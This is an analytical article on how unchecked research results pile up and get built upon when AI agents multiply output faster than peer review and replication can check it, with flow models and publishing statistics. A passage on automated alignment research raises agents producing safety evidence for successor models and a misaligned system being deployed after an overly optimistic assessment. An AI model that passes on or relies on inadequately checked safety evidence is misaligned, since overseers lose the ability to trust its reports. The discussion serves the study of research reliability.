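# Growth of unverified dependency depth when automated research outpaces verification

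## Research results that rest on unchecked results

A physicist who relies on a colleague's theorem, or a doctor who relies on a published blood test, usually doesn't repeat the earlier work. Unverified dependency depth is the number of consecutive unchecked results between a new result and the nearest checked result it rests on, counting the new one. A field that has time to check most of its work can keep this number small. AI agents (language models that use tools and carry out long tasks with little supervision) may change that, because they can multiply a field's output much faster than the field can add people and methods to check it.

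A *result* is a claim that later work can use, such as a theorem, a measurement, the evaluation of a trained model, or a method said to work. A *premise* is an earlier result whose falsehood would undermine the new one. Many citations are not to premises, because authors also cite for background or to give credit. Linking each result to its premises gives a *dependency graph*. Ben-Eliezer, Mikulincer and colleagues (2022) describe knowledge as such a graph in *Is This Correct?*. Its arrows can never form a loop, because a new result can only build on results that already exist.

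### Five results in a chain

Suppose that five results about a drug appear at intervals of six months, and that each has the previous one as its premise.

| Result | Checked? | Unverified depth |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A dye glows when it meets a certain protein | Yes | 0 |
| 2. A blood test using the dye measures the protein in patients | No | 1 |
| 3. A trial using the blood test finds that a drug lowers the protein | Yes | 0 |
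| 4. A model fitted to the trial predicts the effect of each dose | No | 1 |
| 5. A dosing schedule follows from the model | No | 2 |

The dosing schedule has a depth of two, counting down from the schedule itself. Nobody has checked the schedule or the dose model, but a second team has repeated the trial, so the count stops before the trial. If nobody had repeated it, the count would have included the trial and the blood test and stopped at the dye, for a depth of four.

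The count stops at the trial even though the trial relies on an unchecked blood test. Stopping there is justified only if the second team measured the protein with a different technique, so that its finding would hold even if the blood test were faulty. Checking only the trial's statistics would leave its result just as dependent on the blood test as before.

The *unverified stock* is the number of results produced but not yet checked. Here it is three: the blood test, the dose model and the schedule. The *built-upon unverified stock* is the part of it that already serves as a premise for other results. Here that is the blood test and the dose model, since nothing rests on the schedule yet. The *generation time* (τ) is the time between one result and the next one built on it, here six months. The *verification lag* (L) is the time from a result's appearance to its check. If another laboratory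 took fifteen months to confirm the dye, the blood test and the trial would both have appeared before the confirmation.

Production and verification rates are measured across a whole field. Suppose researchers in a field produce 1,000 results a year and check 800 of them. The field's *production rate* (λ) is 1,000, its *verification rate* (μ) is 800, and its *verified share* (v), the fraction of results that get checked, is μ/λ, or 0.8. (The formula holds when production exceeds checking.) Now suppose that, with AI agents, the field's output rises to 10,000 results a year, of which 1,600 are checked. Although checking has doubled, the verified share has fallen to 0.16, and the number of results that go unchecked each year has risen from 200 to 8,400.

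### What counts as a check

A check counts towards μ only if it is good enough to justify relying on the result, and that standard depends on the kind of result. Checking a theorem means reading the proof step by step, checking a computation means rerunning the code on the same data, and checking an experiment means collecting new data. *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (US National Academies, 2019) gives the standard names for the last two. Reproducibility means getting consistent results from the original data and code, and replicability means getting them from new data on the same question.

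Mathematics also has formal proof checking. *Lean-Quantum* (Kasaura, Tsukamoto and colleagues, 2026) uses the proof assistant Lean for quantum theory. A Lean proof is written as code, and a small trusted program accepts it only if every step follows from explicit definitions and theorems that have already passed the same check.

These checks support different claims. Zong and Zhang (2026) arrange them as a ladder in *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer*. Checking a single proof step or figure is near the bottom, followed by a technical audit, running the released code, reproduction, and independent replication. Running the code can show that it produces the stated outputs, but replication is needed to test whether the finding holds up on independent evidence.

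The difference is large in practice. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) summarises SCORE, a project that tested claims from social and behavioural science journals published between 2009 and 2018. Of 143 papers whose analysis other researchers repeated, 74% reproduced at least approximately and 54% precisely. Of 164 papers whose question researchers tested again with new data, 49% replicated. The two samples differ, so the percentages do not subtract neatly, but the project also found that its various measures of credibility were only weakly related to one another. Passing one kind of check is thus poor evidence of passing another. (A failed replication does not prove the original wrong either; the National Academies' committee points out that an unknown source of variation can produce one.)

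The papers in SCORE had all appeared in journals, but peer reviewers often miss most of a paper's errors. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, sent 607 reviewers of the medical journal *BMJ* three papers, each with nine major errors planted in it. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, and training them helped little. Other controlled trials have had similar results. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, report that reviewers usually catch between a quarter and a third of the planted flaws.

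Published results can go unchecked partly because reviewers often do not open the part of the work where the error would be. *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* (2026) reports one economist's experience that none of the referees in economic theory seemed, judging by their reports, to have read the proofs. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), in which scientists rated reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals, includes a similar remark. An AI reviewer had found a fault in one paper's code that, if real, made the core data wrong, and the scientist rating the review commented that a human reviewer would not have opened the raw code. Some referees do check proofs line by line, but publication alone does not show that this happened, so a result supported only by a journal's acceptance should be counted as unverified.

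### Own errors and inherited errors

A result can be wrong because its new step contains a mistake (an *own error*) or because the step is sound but a premise is false (an *inherited error*). Ben-Eliezer and colleagues call these primary and secondary errors. The *per-step error rate* (ε) is the probability that a result is wrong when all its premises are right. In the drug example, an arithmetic mistake in the dose model is the model's own error, and the dosing schedule inherits it, however careful the work on the schedule was. Someone who checks the schedule's reasoning but takes the model as given will find nothing wrong. Ben-Eliezer and colleagues note that studies of error in the scientific literature have mostly ignored inherited errors because the dependencies are hard to understand and control.

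A real example comes from quantum information theory. In 2010 Fernando Brandão and Martin Plenio published the generalised quantum Stein's lemma, a theorem about how well an experimenter can tell many copies of one quantum state from a whole set of alternatives. Twelve years later, they and other researchers reported a gap in the proof (Berta, Brandão and colleagues, 2022, *On a gap in the proof of the generalised quantum Stein's lemma*). One member of the group had found a mistake in a newer preprint that used the 2010 methods, which led back to the original proof.

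The group then checked how later results depended on the lemma. Papers on whether entanglement can be converted from one form to another and back without loss had used it as a premise, and so had a 2015 extension to other quantum resources. Their main results could "no longer be considered proven". Other results that seemed to rely on the lemma turned out not to need it. One important proof did need it, but still held after modifications. Separating these groups required reading the papers, because a list of those citing the 2010 article would not have shown which group each belonged to.

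The lemma turned out to be true. Kasaura and colleagues describe two later proofs, one of them under weaker assumptions than the original. Meiburg, Lessa and Soldati (2025), in *A Formalization of the Generalized Quantum Stein's Lemma in Lean*, translated one of these proofs into code and corrected minor imprecisions in it. An inequality that the proof took from earlier literature stayed in the code as a placeholder, which Lean accepts temporarily without a proof. Kasaura and colleagues supplied the missing proof in 2026. When a premise fails, the results that depend on it may still be true, but the failure removes the grounds for believing them until somebody finds new ones. In this case the grounds had been missing for twelve years before anyone noticed.

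### When checking becomes a debt

Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) argue in *Managing Verification Debt* that an unchecked result becomes a liability when someone relies on it. In their account, a speculative idea can stay unverified while researchers explore, as long as its provisional status is visible and nobody treats it as established. Once someone designs an experiment around the idea, uses it to inform an analysis, or makes it a premise of another claim, there is *verification debt*, meaning checking still owed on a result that already supports something else.

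In the drug example, the dose model carried no verification debt for its first six months because no other result built on it. It took on debt when the dosing schedule was built on it, although the model itself had not changed. The schedule is also unchecked, but it carries no debt yet because nothing builds on it. The built-upon unverified stock is therefore a count of the results that carry verification debt.

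Celik and Al-Hashimi stress that debt does not mean a result is wrong; many indebted results will prove sound. But each further step makes a mistake at the bottom more damaging and the original basis harder to reconstruct. *The Human Guarantee* (2026), an open letter from early-career geoscientists, adds that repeated citation can make an initial error harder to identify and correct, and that "citation does not constitute replication".

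Using a result is also a way of testing it, and Zong and Zhang rank successful downstream use highest on their ladder. Researchers found the gap in the Stein's lemma proof because they were still working with its methods. But that took twelve years. A user who takes a premise as given can work with it for a long time without touching the faulty part, so how often use exposes errors depends on how far back users check the results they rely on.

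Other writers use the term more broadly. Zong and Zhang apply "verification debt" to any backlog of unresolved claims, whether or not anything rests on them. According to the technology outlet LeadDev, Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, had earlier used it in software for the understanding that engineers must rebuild during review when a machine has written the code. The narrower meaning is more useful for chains of results because it separates claims that nothing rests on from claims that can pass on their errors. Zero verification debt is not a sensible target. Celik and Al-Hashimi concede that exhaustive verification would halt research, and their proposed map of dependencies, with decision points, is a way to choose which claims to verify first.

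### Two questions about AI agents

When production runs ahead of checking, the stock of unverified results that other work builds on grows at a rate that depends on whether and how soon new results are used, not only on how many are unverified. In the imagined field, 8,400 unchecked results a year would do little damage if nobody used them, but a great deal if each became a premise within weeks.

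AI agents might come to make fewer mistakes per result than people do. A field could then leave far more of its work unchecked and still be more reliable than before, or the longer chains of dependent results could cancel out the improvement.

*The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, describes an already widening gap between scientific output and the ability to check it, which autonomous agents make far worse. Gusev and Bernal Neira of Purdue University ran agents for a few weeks on ordinary subscriptions and estimated that one person would need more than seven months to review the output. Researchers can also build on a new result within weeks. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, driven by a smooth outside force, can break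 down in finite time. By the end of the month, Gusev and Bernal Neira could point to two papers that took the construction as stated without checking the proof. The construction had been checked in Lean within a day of the proof, but most fields have no equivalent tool.

Unchecked results are most dangerous in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. Agents already do some of this research. In one experiment in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 5 further trained an unfinished version of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, and brought its alignment score close to that of the released version. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains that in most sciences, later experiments or real-world failures expose missed errors,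 whereas developers of a powerful AI system may discover that a safety assessment was too optimistic by deploying a misaligned system, which could be catastrophic. The plan the paper examines is also a chain, in which each generation of agents helps produce the evidence that the next is safe.

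## How fast research is produced and how fast it is checked

No field counts its results or its checks, so estimates of λ have to start from the number of manuscripts, and estimates of μ from the number of peer reviews. Publishers count both, but they are loose proxies.

### Submissions as a measure of production

*The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) collects recent submission figures for two large publishers and for arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before review. Zong and Zhang give recent submission figures for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

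| Where | Earlier | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsevier journals | 3.5 million (2024) | 4.2 million | about 20% |
| Springer Nature | 2.3 million (2024) | 3.1 million | more than 30% |
| arXiv | 248,823 (2024) | 284,486 | 14.3% |
| NeurIPS main track | 9,467 (2020) | 21,575 | 128%, or about 18% a year |

For comparison, Achim cites an estimate that the scientific literature grew by 4–6% a year over much of the twentieth century.

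The organisations reported all of these numbers themselves. Elsevier's are in the annual reports of its parent company, RELX, and Elsevier repeats the latest one in *Advancing human progress together*. Springer Nature's 2024 figure is from that year's annual report, which Knowledgespeak's *Springer Nature reports growth in open access and AI-powered publishing enhancements* summarises. The submission counts for arXiv are on its statistics page, and those for NeurIPS are in a blog post by the 2025 programme chairs.

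Submission totals can count the same paper several times, because authors often send a rejected paper to another journal. Publications have grown more slowly than submissions. Springer Nature published 482,000 articles in 2024 and 539,000 in 2025, a rise of 12%, while its submissions rose by about a third.

The same gap shows up in ScholarOne, a submission system that many journals share. Dahl (2026) reports in *Is Growth Always Good News?* that decisions on submissions rose by 43% between 2022 and 2025, while desk rejections, which editors make without sending the paper to reviewers, rose by 72%. Editors desk-rejected 1.69 papers per acceptance in 2022 and 2.49 in 2025. These figures imply that acceptances grew by only about 17% (own calculation).

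Growth has since sped up. Submissions to ScholarOne journals were 33% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, compared with a 17% rise the year before. Submissions rose 81% at the smallest journals and 20% at the largest. Dahl, who runs ScholarOne, notes that this pattern could come from low-effort AI papers aimed at journals with little capacity to screen them or from ordinary growth in new research communities, and the data are not enough to tell which.

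Submission counts therefore probably overstate the growth of λ. Publication counts may understate it, because other researchers can build on a preprint as soon as it appears, even if no journal ever accepts it.

Total submissions also reflect yearly changes unrelated to AI. A 2025 study in *Science* by Kusumegi and colleagues, which Achim cites, comes closer to isolating AI's effect. They estimated that researchers produced 24% to 89% more manuscripts after adopting language models, depending on the field and the researcher.

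Even the top of that range is less than a doubling. The tenfold jump in the imagined field is a scenario for agents that carry out research themselves, and it is much larger than any increase in these statistics. Output would take between twelve and thirteen years to grow tenfold at Elsevier's 20% a year, and about eight years at ScholarOne's latest 33%.

### Reviews as a measure of checking

Peer reviewers accepted 43% of invitations in 2018 and only 22% in 2024. This drop is the most quoted sign that checking is under strain. The figures come from a 2026 report by Silverchair, the company behind ScholarOne, as summarized in NISO's *New Report Highlights Trends and Challenges in Peer Review* (2026).

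The second date is probably a year too early. Silverchair's *Everyone in scholarly publishing has heard the warning* describes eight years of data, gives the growth of the reviewer pool from 2018 to 2025, and reports that an editor now needs 4.5 invitations to secure one review, so about 22% of invitations produce a review. American Nurse's *The Writing Mind* also dates the fall to 2018–2025, with invitations per reviewer rising from 2.3 to 4.5. The data in the previous edition, Silverchair's *The Future of Peer Review Report* (2025), stop at 2024. Citing those data, a reader commenting on Dahl's article put the fall at almost one-third, which would make the 2024 rate near 29%.

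Whatever the exact year, an increase in invitations to more than twice the 2018 number made up for the halved acceptance rate. Doubling invitations at 22/43 of the old acceptance rate would give about 1.02 times as many accepted reviews as in 2018, or somewhat more if invitations rose well past double (own calculation). Since the pool of reviewers grew by 54%, the average person in it took on roughly a third fewer reviews. Most of the new capacity came from Asia. Between 2018 and 2024, reviewer output grew by 93% in South Asia and 80% in Southeast Asia, and shrank slightly in Western Europe and North America.

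The total amount of reviewing has probably stayed flat or risen a little while submissions climbed, and editors have handled part of the difference by rejecting more papers without review. Reviewers' reluctance predates language models, so the models can't be its main cause. Achim cites a study of six ecology and evolution journals in which the share of review invitations that led to a completed review fell from about 56% in 2003 to 37% in 2015.

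Counts of reviewers are even less informative. Springer Nature's *Annual Report 2025* mentions more than a million reviewers, and NeurIPS had over 20,000 in 2025, but neither number shows how many hours reviewers spent or what they looked at.

Using peer review as a stand-in for μ overestimates it, because reviewers miss most planted errors and often do not open the proof or the code. Replication would be a better measure, but the best-known replication figures, such as the 49% success rate in the SCORE project, give the share of *tested* claims that held up, which is evidence about how often results are wrong. Estimating μ requires the number of results tested each year, which publishers' statistics do not record.

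A simple identity helps to organise what could move μ (own notation):

μ = H / h

H is the hours of competent checking available per year, and h is the hours one check takes. In the imagined field, the number of checks per year, μ, could have doubled from 800 to 1,600 because checkers put in twice the hours or because each check took half as long. To keep the verified share at 0.8 with 10,000 results a year, the field would need 8,000 checks a year, ten times the original 800.

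### Why cheaper research can reduce the supply of reviewers

Achim's model is about H. It has three kinds of participant, and they move in order.

1. An editor announces how deeply reviewers will examine papers of each *scope*, meaning how broad and ambitious a paper is. The editor can see scope but cannot see how good the underlying work is. The aim is to get the most *verified value*, the expected scientific contribution that review establishes, out of the available hours.
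2. Researchers, who do know how good their own projects are, choose a scope. More scope takes more effort to produce.
3. Reviewers, who are volunteers, decide how many hours to offer before they know which papers they will get. They offer more when the average hour of reviewing establishes more.

An hour spent on strong work establishes more than an hour spent on weak work, so the editor wants to steer reviewers towards strong work. Scope makes this possible as long as weak researchers do not find it worthwhile to imitate strong ones. In words, Achim's condition is:

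what a weak researcher gains from the review given to ambitious papers ≤ the extra cost of producing an ambitious paper

Suppose a weak researcher would gain 10 units by submitting an ambitious paper instead of a modest one, but would lose 12 to the extra effort (the numbers are invented). Weak researchers then submit modest papers, and an ambitious paper is a sign of strong work. If AI cuts the loss from extra effort to 3, weak researchers come out ahead by submitting ambitious papers too, and the editor can no longer infer much from a paper's ambition.

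The editor can respond by demanding more scope until imitation takes a lot of work again. But reviewers have to examine the added material, and Achim proves that holding the gain at any fixed level this way eventually takes more than any finite amount of reviewer time. The editor can instead shrink the gain to 3 by reviewing ambitious papers less deeply and modest ones more deeply, but this moves reviewer hours away from the work where they establish the most. In some versions of the model, the editor ends up treating all papers alike.

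Past some level of technology, a fixed number of reviewer hours therefore establishes no more knowledge than it did before, even when the editor makes the best possible choices, and under further conditions it establishes strictly less. Reviewers then react. They supply hours up to the point where

C′(T) = φ · V / T

T is total reviewing hours, V is the verified value they produce, φ is the weight reviewers give to making a contribution, and C′(T) is the burden on them of one more hour. In the model, making writing easier doesn't change that burden. When V falls, so does the right-hand side, so reviewers offer fewer hours, which lowers V again. If a 1% increase in hours would raise V by 0.5%, and the total burden of reviewing rises with the square of the hours, the reduction in hours makes the original loss one-third larger.

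The result reverses if the editor can observe quality directly. Nobody gains by imitating strong work, so the editor can assign reviewer hours directly to it, and scope no longer has to act as a deterrent. Making research easier to produce then makes more projects worth submitting, and verified value and reviewer hours both rise or stay level. The bottleneck therefore arises because quality is hidden, and the remedies Achim examines follow from this. A reliable signal of quality before review would raise both verified value and reviewer hours, as would faster checking. A submission fee that rises with scope could restore the lost signal, but a flat fee would not, because it adds the same cost to modest and ambitious papers.

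The number of researchers in the model is fixed, and each submits one project. The decline therefore occurs without a large increase in papers, which in a real field would add to it. Achim also treats authors and reviewers as separate people, and notes that if they were the same, a surge in writing would also leave them less time for reviewing.

Some evidence suggests that the signal is weakening. Kusumegi and colleagues found that more sophisticated prose was associated with a lower chance of publication among manuscripts written with language models, but a higher chance among others. Polish differs from scope, but editors have relied on both. The evidence that reviewers are withdrawing for the reason Achim gives is much weaker. Acceptance rates were falling long before language models arrived, and total reviewing has not clearly shrunk. The model also gives no estimate of the threshold,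 so it can't be used to tell whether a particular field has crossed it.

### When a check costs more than the result

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) compares the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the output, across the whole economy and not just in research. The cost of automation falls exponentially as computing power and recorded knowledge accumulate. The cost of verification falls slowly if at all, because it depends on human time and on how long it takes to find out whether the output was right. As the two costs diverge, agents can cheaply do more and more tasks whose results people can't afford to check. The *verifiable share* is the part of agents' output that people can afford to check.

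The verifiable share differs from the verified share v, because people may skip a check that fits their budget. If nobody exceeds their budget, v is at most the verifiable share.

Catalini and colleagues use the two costs to explain why the first popular AI products were chat, images and short pieces of code, which a user can judge in seconds. Agents can do longer and riskier tasks cheaply, but checking their output is expensive. Competition still pushes firms to use the unchecked output, because the firm benefits at once while other people bear much of the risk. Researchers have a similar incentive, since the author of an unchecked result gets the credit and whoever builds on it inherits any errors.

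They also expect the supply of human checkers to shrink. Experts learn to judge work by first doing the routine parts, so if agents take over those parts, fewer people will become experts. Meanwhile, existing experts turn their knowledge into training data for the systems that replace them. These predictions are theoretical and have no measurements behind them, and the whole argument depends on verification continuing to require human time.

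*Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (Ma, 2026) applies similar reasoning to scientific papers. Writing a plausible paper used to take expertise and months of work, which kept out much unreliable work without anyone having planned it. Peer review can cope as long as the time needed to check one paper, multiplied by the number of papers, stays within the community's capacity, or hλ ≤ H in the notation above. If a full check takes 20 hours, the imagined field spends 32,000 hours a year on its 1,600 checks and would need 200,000 to check everything.

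Ma attributes much of h to the way researchers write. An author knows which evidence supports which claim but writes it up as prose, so every later checker has to work out the structure again. This part of h could fall if authors recorded the structure once.

Laboratory work also takes time that is harder to reduce. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes how the microbiologist José Penadés gave an unpublished problem to the company's Co-Scientist agent. Within two days, its top-ranked explanation was the one his team had spent most of a decade working to prove. Agents have done far less to shorten the work of proving an explanation. Cells need time to grow and reactions need time to finish, even in an automated laboratory, so extra staff or computing power can shorten such a check only so far.

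### AI as a checker

The main reply to both theories is that AI also checks research. Achim assumes that AI leaves the cost of reviewing unchanged, and Catalini and colleagues assume that verification stays slow. If AI cuts h as fast as it raises λ, the verified share need not fall. Achim's results support this reply, since better verification technology raises both reviewer supply and verified knowledge in the model.

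In Silverchair's survey, 53% of reviewers said they use AI for review tasks, mostly without guidance from publishers. Ma cites a report in *Nature* that AI had generated 21% of the reviews for one major AI conference. In mathematics, Google DeepMind's Aletheia pairs a system that writes proofs with one that looks for flaws and sends the proofs back for revision. In February 2026 it solved six of the ten unpublished research problems in a challenge called First Proof. Formal proof checkers are more rigorous, but they only work on results that someone has translated into code.

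These figures show that AI takes part in checking, but a review that takes less time to write may not catch more errors. A checker's *recall* (the share of real errors it finds) and *precision* (the share of its warnings that are correct) matter more.

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tested how well AI models find errors in published papers. Its benchmark, SPOT, contains 83 papers with 91 errors serious enough to have led to a correction or retraction. The papers' authors and human annotators confirmed the errors. The best model, OpenAI's o3, had a recall of 21.1% and a precision of 6.1%, and the others scored near zero. Over eight runs, models rarely found the same error again, so a single run that reported no errors was weak evidence that a paper had none.

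Across the whole set, those rates imply that o3 found about 19 of the errors and issued roughly 300 other warnings (own calculation). Some of those warnings may have pointed to real errors that nobody had documented, so the true precision may be higher.

SPOT's scores describe models from early 2025. AI has improved so much since then that the scores should not be used to estimate how well checkers perform in late 2026, but they still influence the debate. When Zong and Zhang wrote in October 2026 that automated systems miss many serious errors, they cited three studies, two of which, including SPOT, were from 2025. A current estimate would require the same kind of test on current models, using naturally occurring errors and counting false alarms.

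Ma still doubts that better AI would be enough, because paper mills and careless authors can keep using cheap, unreliable systems however good the best ones become. This point is sound, although a strong checker would catch much of their output. Ma also argues that checking has to happen paper by paper and is harder to run in parallel than writing. This is less convincing for work that exists entirely as text, code and data, because a journal can run a checking program on every manuscript as easily as authors can run a writing program. The argument does hold for laboratory results, for the reason Google DeepMind gives.

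AI also creates checking work. In a survey cited by Achim, 46% of scientists who said that AI saves them time reported spending more than a quarter of the time saved on checking its output.

### How much an imperfect check counts

Suppose a checker catches a fraction c of the errors in the results it examines, and that authors then correct or withdraw those results. If a fraction ε of the results are wrong, n perfect checks remove nε errors, and n imperfect ones remove cnε. That is as many as cn perfect checks would remove, so each imperfect check counts as c of a check. (This derivation and the ones below are own work. They assume that checkers do not pick out the results most likely to be wrong.)

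Passing a weak checker makes a result only slightly more likely to be correct. If 10% of results are wrong and the checker catches 30% of errors, 7.2% of the results that pass are still wrong, compared with 1.1% if it catches 90%.

A check that also produces false alarms counts for less than c, because somebody has to look into each warning. With o3's precision on SPOT, a person would have to go through about sixteen warnings to find one documented error. Such a checker would produce nearly four warnings per paper, so running it on the 8,400 results that the imagined field leaves unchecked each year would produce about 32,000 warnings, twenty for every full check the field carries out.

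The discount is also larger when the checker shares the author's blind spots. An AI author has usually fixed the mistakes it could recognise, so the remaining errors are mostly of kinds it cannot recognise. A second copy of the same model is likely to miss them too. If a fraction s of the remaining errors lie in this shared blind spot, and the checker catches a fraction c of the rest, each check counts as c(1 − s) of a full check.

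Repeating the check does not solve this. With c = 0.6 and s = 0.5, one pass catches 30% of the remaining errors, three catch 47%, and no number of passes can catch more than half. Three checkers with unrelated weaknesses, each catching 60%, would together catch 94%. For this reason, Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to verify AI can create false confidence. Zong and Zhang propose a formula for assigning checking work that gives less weight to checkers who share a laboratory, model or code with the author.

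In the imagined field, suppose people still carry out 1,600 full checks a year and an AI checker examines the other 8,400 results. Counting each AI check at its discounted value gives these effective verified shares, before any allowance for false alarms:

| Share of visible errors caught (c) | No shared blind spot | Half of errors in a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| 0.6 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
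| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.54 |

Even a poor AI checker improves on 0.16, because it can examine all the work. But to return to the 0.8 the field had before the agents arrived, it must catch about 76% of the errors that remain in the work it examines. If half of those errors are in a shared blind spot, no catch rate c is high enough to reach 0.8.

Human checks also miss errors, so their number should be adjusted in the same way. Reviewers in the *BMJ* experiment found about 29% of the major errors in the first paper they read. If the field's 1,600 checks were ordinary peer reviews with that detection rate, they would be equivalent to about 460 checks that caught every major error.

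## How the stock of unchecked results grows

A result that nobody checks this year is still unchecked next year, so each year's shortfall adds to the last. While there is a backlog, the unverified stock U changes at the rate

dU/dt = λ − μ

because researchers add λ results a year and checkers remove μ. (This flow model and the calculations based on it are own work. They assume that results arrive steadily, that checkers stay busy while results are waiting, and that a result leaves the stock only when someone checks it.) If both rates are constant, the stock grows in a straight line from its starting value U₀:

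U(t) = U₀ + (λ − μ)t

In the imagined field, the backlog grew by 200 results a year before the agents arrived and grows by 8,400 a year afterwards. Output has risen tenfold, but the backlog grows 42 times as fast. Starting from nothing, the backlog reaches 25,200 results after three years. Even if production then stopped, checking them would take almost 16 years at the new checking rate. Before the agents, three years of backlog came to 600 results, which would have taken nine months to check at the old rate.

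Even if the verified share rose back to 0.8, with 8,000 checks a year, the backlog would grow by 2,000 a year, ten times as fast as before.

The multiple of 42 depends heavily on where the field started. If production rises by a factor a and checking by a factor b, the growth of the backlog rises by a factor of

(a − bv) / (1 − v)

where v is the original verified share. As v approaches 1, the denominator approaches zero and the multiple grows without limit. The table shows fields that each produced 1,000 results a year and then went through the same change, with ten times the output and twice the checking.

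| Original verified share | Yearly backlog growth before | After | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500 | 9,000 | 18 |
| 0.8 | 200 | 8,400 | 42 |
| 0.95 | 50 | 8,100 | 162 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 8,020 | 802 |

The field that was almost keeping up has the largest multiple because its old backlog was so small. It still ends up slightly better off than the others in absolute terms, but it has probably had the least practice working with unchecked results, since it used to produce only ten a year.

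A real field might never see a queue like this, because reviewers can spend less time on each result. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) points out that if researchers produce k times as many manuscripts and reviewer capacity stays fixed, the checking time per manuscript falls roughly as 1/k. Suppose again that a full check takes 20 hours. If reviewers in the imagined field spread their time evenly, the checking time per result falls from 16 hours to 3.2. Every result could then be reviewed without a queue forming, but hardly any would be checked well enough to justify relying on it.

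### When production keeps growing faster than checking

Now let production grow exponentially at a rate g and checking at a rate h (here a growth rate, not the hours per check). The stock becomes

U(t) = U₀ + (λ₀/g)(e^(gt) − 1) − (μ₀/h)(e^(ht) − 1)

and the verified share of new results is

v(t) = (μ₀/λ₀) · e^(−(g − h)t)

If g is larger than h, this share shrinks towards zero whatever the starting values. The checked share of all results ever produced also shrinks towards zero, because the total produced eventually grows like e^(gt) and the total checked grows more slowly. The unchecked share therefore tends to one. Spare checking capacity at the start only delays this.

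Suppose production grows by 20% a year, as Elsevier's submissions did in 2025, and checking grows by 5% (an invented figure). A verified share of 0.8 falls to 0.41 after five years and 0.21 after ten. After twelve years it reaches 0.16, the level the imagined field reached in a single jump. A one-off improvement only delays the decline. Doubling the number of checkers at the outset would delay it by about five years, the time the verified share v takes to halve. The growth rate of checking, h, could even be negative if cheaper production drives reviewers away, as in Achim's model.

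The closest published counterpart is a model in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026). It defines *verification pressure* as the number of claims arriving, multiplied by the resources needed to produce decisive evidence for each, divided by the capacity to produce such evidence. Once the pressure exceeds one, the chance that reviewers verify a given claim is one divided by the pressure. In the imagined field, the pressure rises from 1.25 to 6.25, so this chance falls from 0.8 to 0.16, matching the shares given earlier. Because the model counts the resources needed to settle a claim, a simulation that uses few resources but settles little can require more per settled claim than a proof that takes months to read.

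When reviewers can't verify a claim, they judge it by substitutes such as benchmark scores or technical polish. You et al. derive a formula for how closely a paper's score then tracks its real merit. If the errors in these substitutes vary as much as merit does, the correlation falls from 0.98 to 0.77 in the imagined field (own calculation from their formula). Researchers who rely on such scores to decide what to build on will choose worse premises.

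### The race between use and checking

An unchecked result can pass on an error only once another result depends on it. Let β be the rate at which an unused result first becomes a premise, and ν the rate at which someone checks it. In a short time dt, the chance of a first use is β dt and the chance of a check is ν dt. The chance that use comes first is therefore

β / (β + ν)

provided that the two rates are constant and independent. The average wait for a first use is 1/β, which is the generation time τ, and the average wait for a check is 1/ν, which is the verification lag L. The formula can also be written as L/(L + τ).

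If the wait for a first use and the wait for a check both average one year, half of all results become premises before anyone checks them. If agents shorten the average wait for a first use to one week, β rises to 52 per year, and the chance that a result is used before it is checked rises from 0.50 to 0.98. The wait for a check would also have to average one week to bring that chance back to 0.50.

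A growing backlog has a similar effect even if nobody uses results any faster. If checkers pick results at random, each result is checked at a rate of μ/U a year. After three years, this rate is 1.33 in the old field and 0.06 in the new one. If first use takes a year on average, the chance that a result is used before it is checked is about 0.43 in the old field and 0.94 in the new one.

To find the built-upon unverified stock, let A be the unchecked results that nobody has used yet. They grow at λ − (β + ν)A a year, and U − A is the part that others have built on. If every result eventually finds a use, three years of growth from zero give these totals:

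| | Unverified stock | Built upon, if first use takes a year | Built upon, if first use takes a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agents | 600 | 210 | 580 |
| With the agents | 25,200 | 16,400 | 25,000 |

With the agents, the stock of unchecked results that other work builds on is nearly 80 times larger if the speed of reuse stays the same, and about 120 times larger if the time to first use also falls from a year to a week.

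### How much of the backlog anyone uses

If most results are never used, most of the backlog is harmless. But Harzing (2025), in *Myth busted*, found that all but one of 370 articles published in eight management journals in 2020 had been cited by 2025. Many researchers believe that most papers are never cited, and Harzing traced much of this belief to two news items in *Science* from 1990 and 1991. The earlier one reported that 55% of papers published between 1981 and 1985 had no citations five years later, but the count included editorials, obituaries and meeting abstracts.

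Larger datasets also show that most articles are cited at least once. *Uncited articles and their effect on the concentration of citations* (Kozlowski, Andersen and Larivière, 2023) reports that, in Web of Science data excluding self-citations, the share of articles still uncited after ten years fell from 34% for 1980 to 11% for 2010.

The share of papers that remain uncited depends strongly on how long one waits, as *Uncited papers are not unread* (2020) stresses. *Eleven Years of BRACIS* (2026) reports that 128 of the Brazilian AI conference's 147 papers from 2025 were still uncited in May 2026, but only around 12% of papers at least three years old were. The share also varies between fields and databases. *Citation Analysis of Computer Systems Papers* (2023) found that only 1.5% of about 2,090 papers from 2017 were uncited after five years, and quotes an earlier estimate of 44.8% for computer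 science as a whole.

However, a paper can cite a result without using it as a premise. The search engine Semantic Scholar labels some citations as "influential", and *An Analysis of the Impact of Gold Open Access Publications* (2024) found that only about 12% of citations qualified, even among papers with at least one influential citation. This figure does not measure the share of papers that ever become premises, but that share must be lower than the share that are ever cited.

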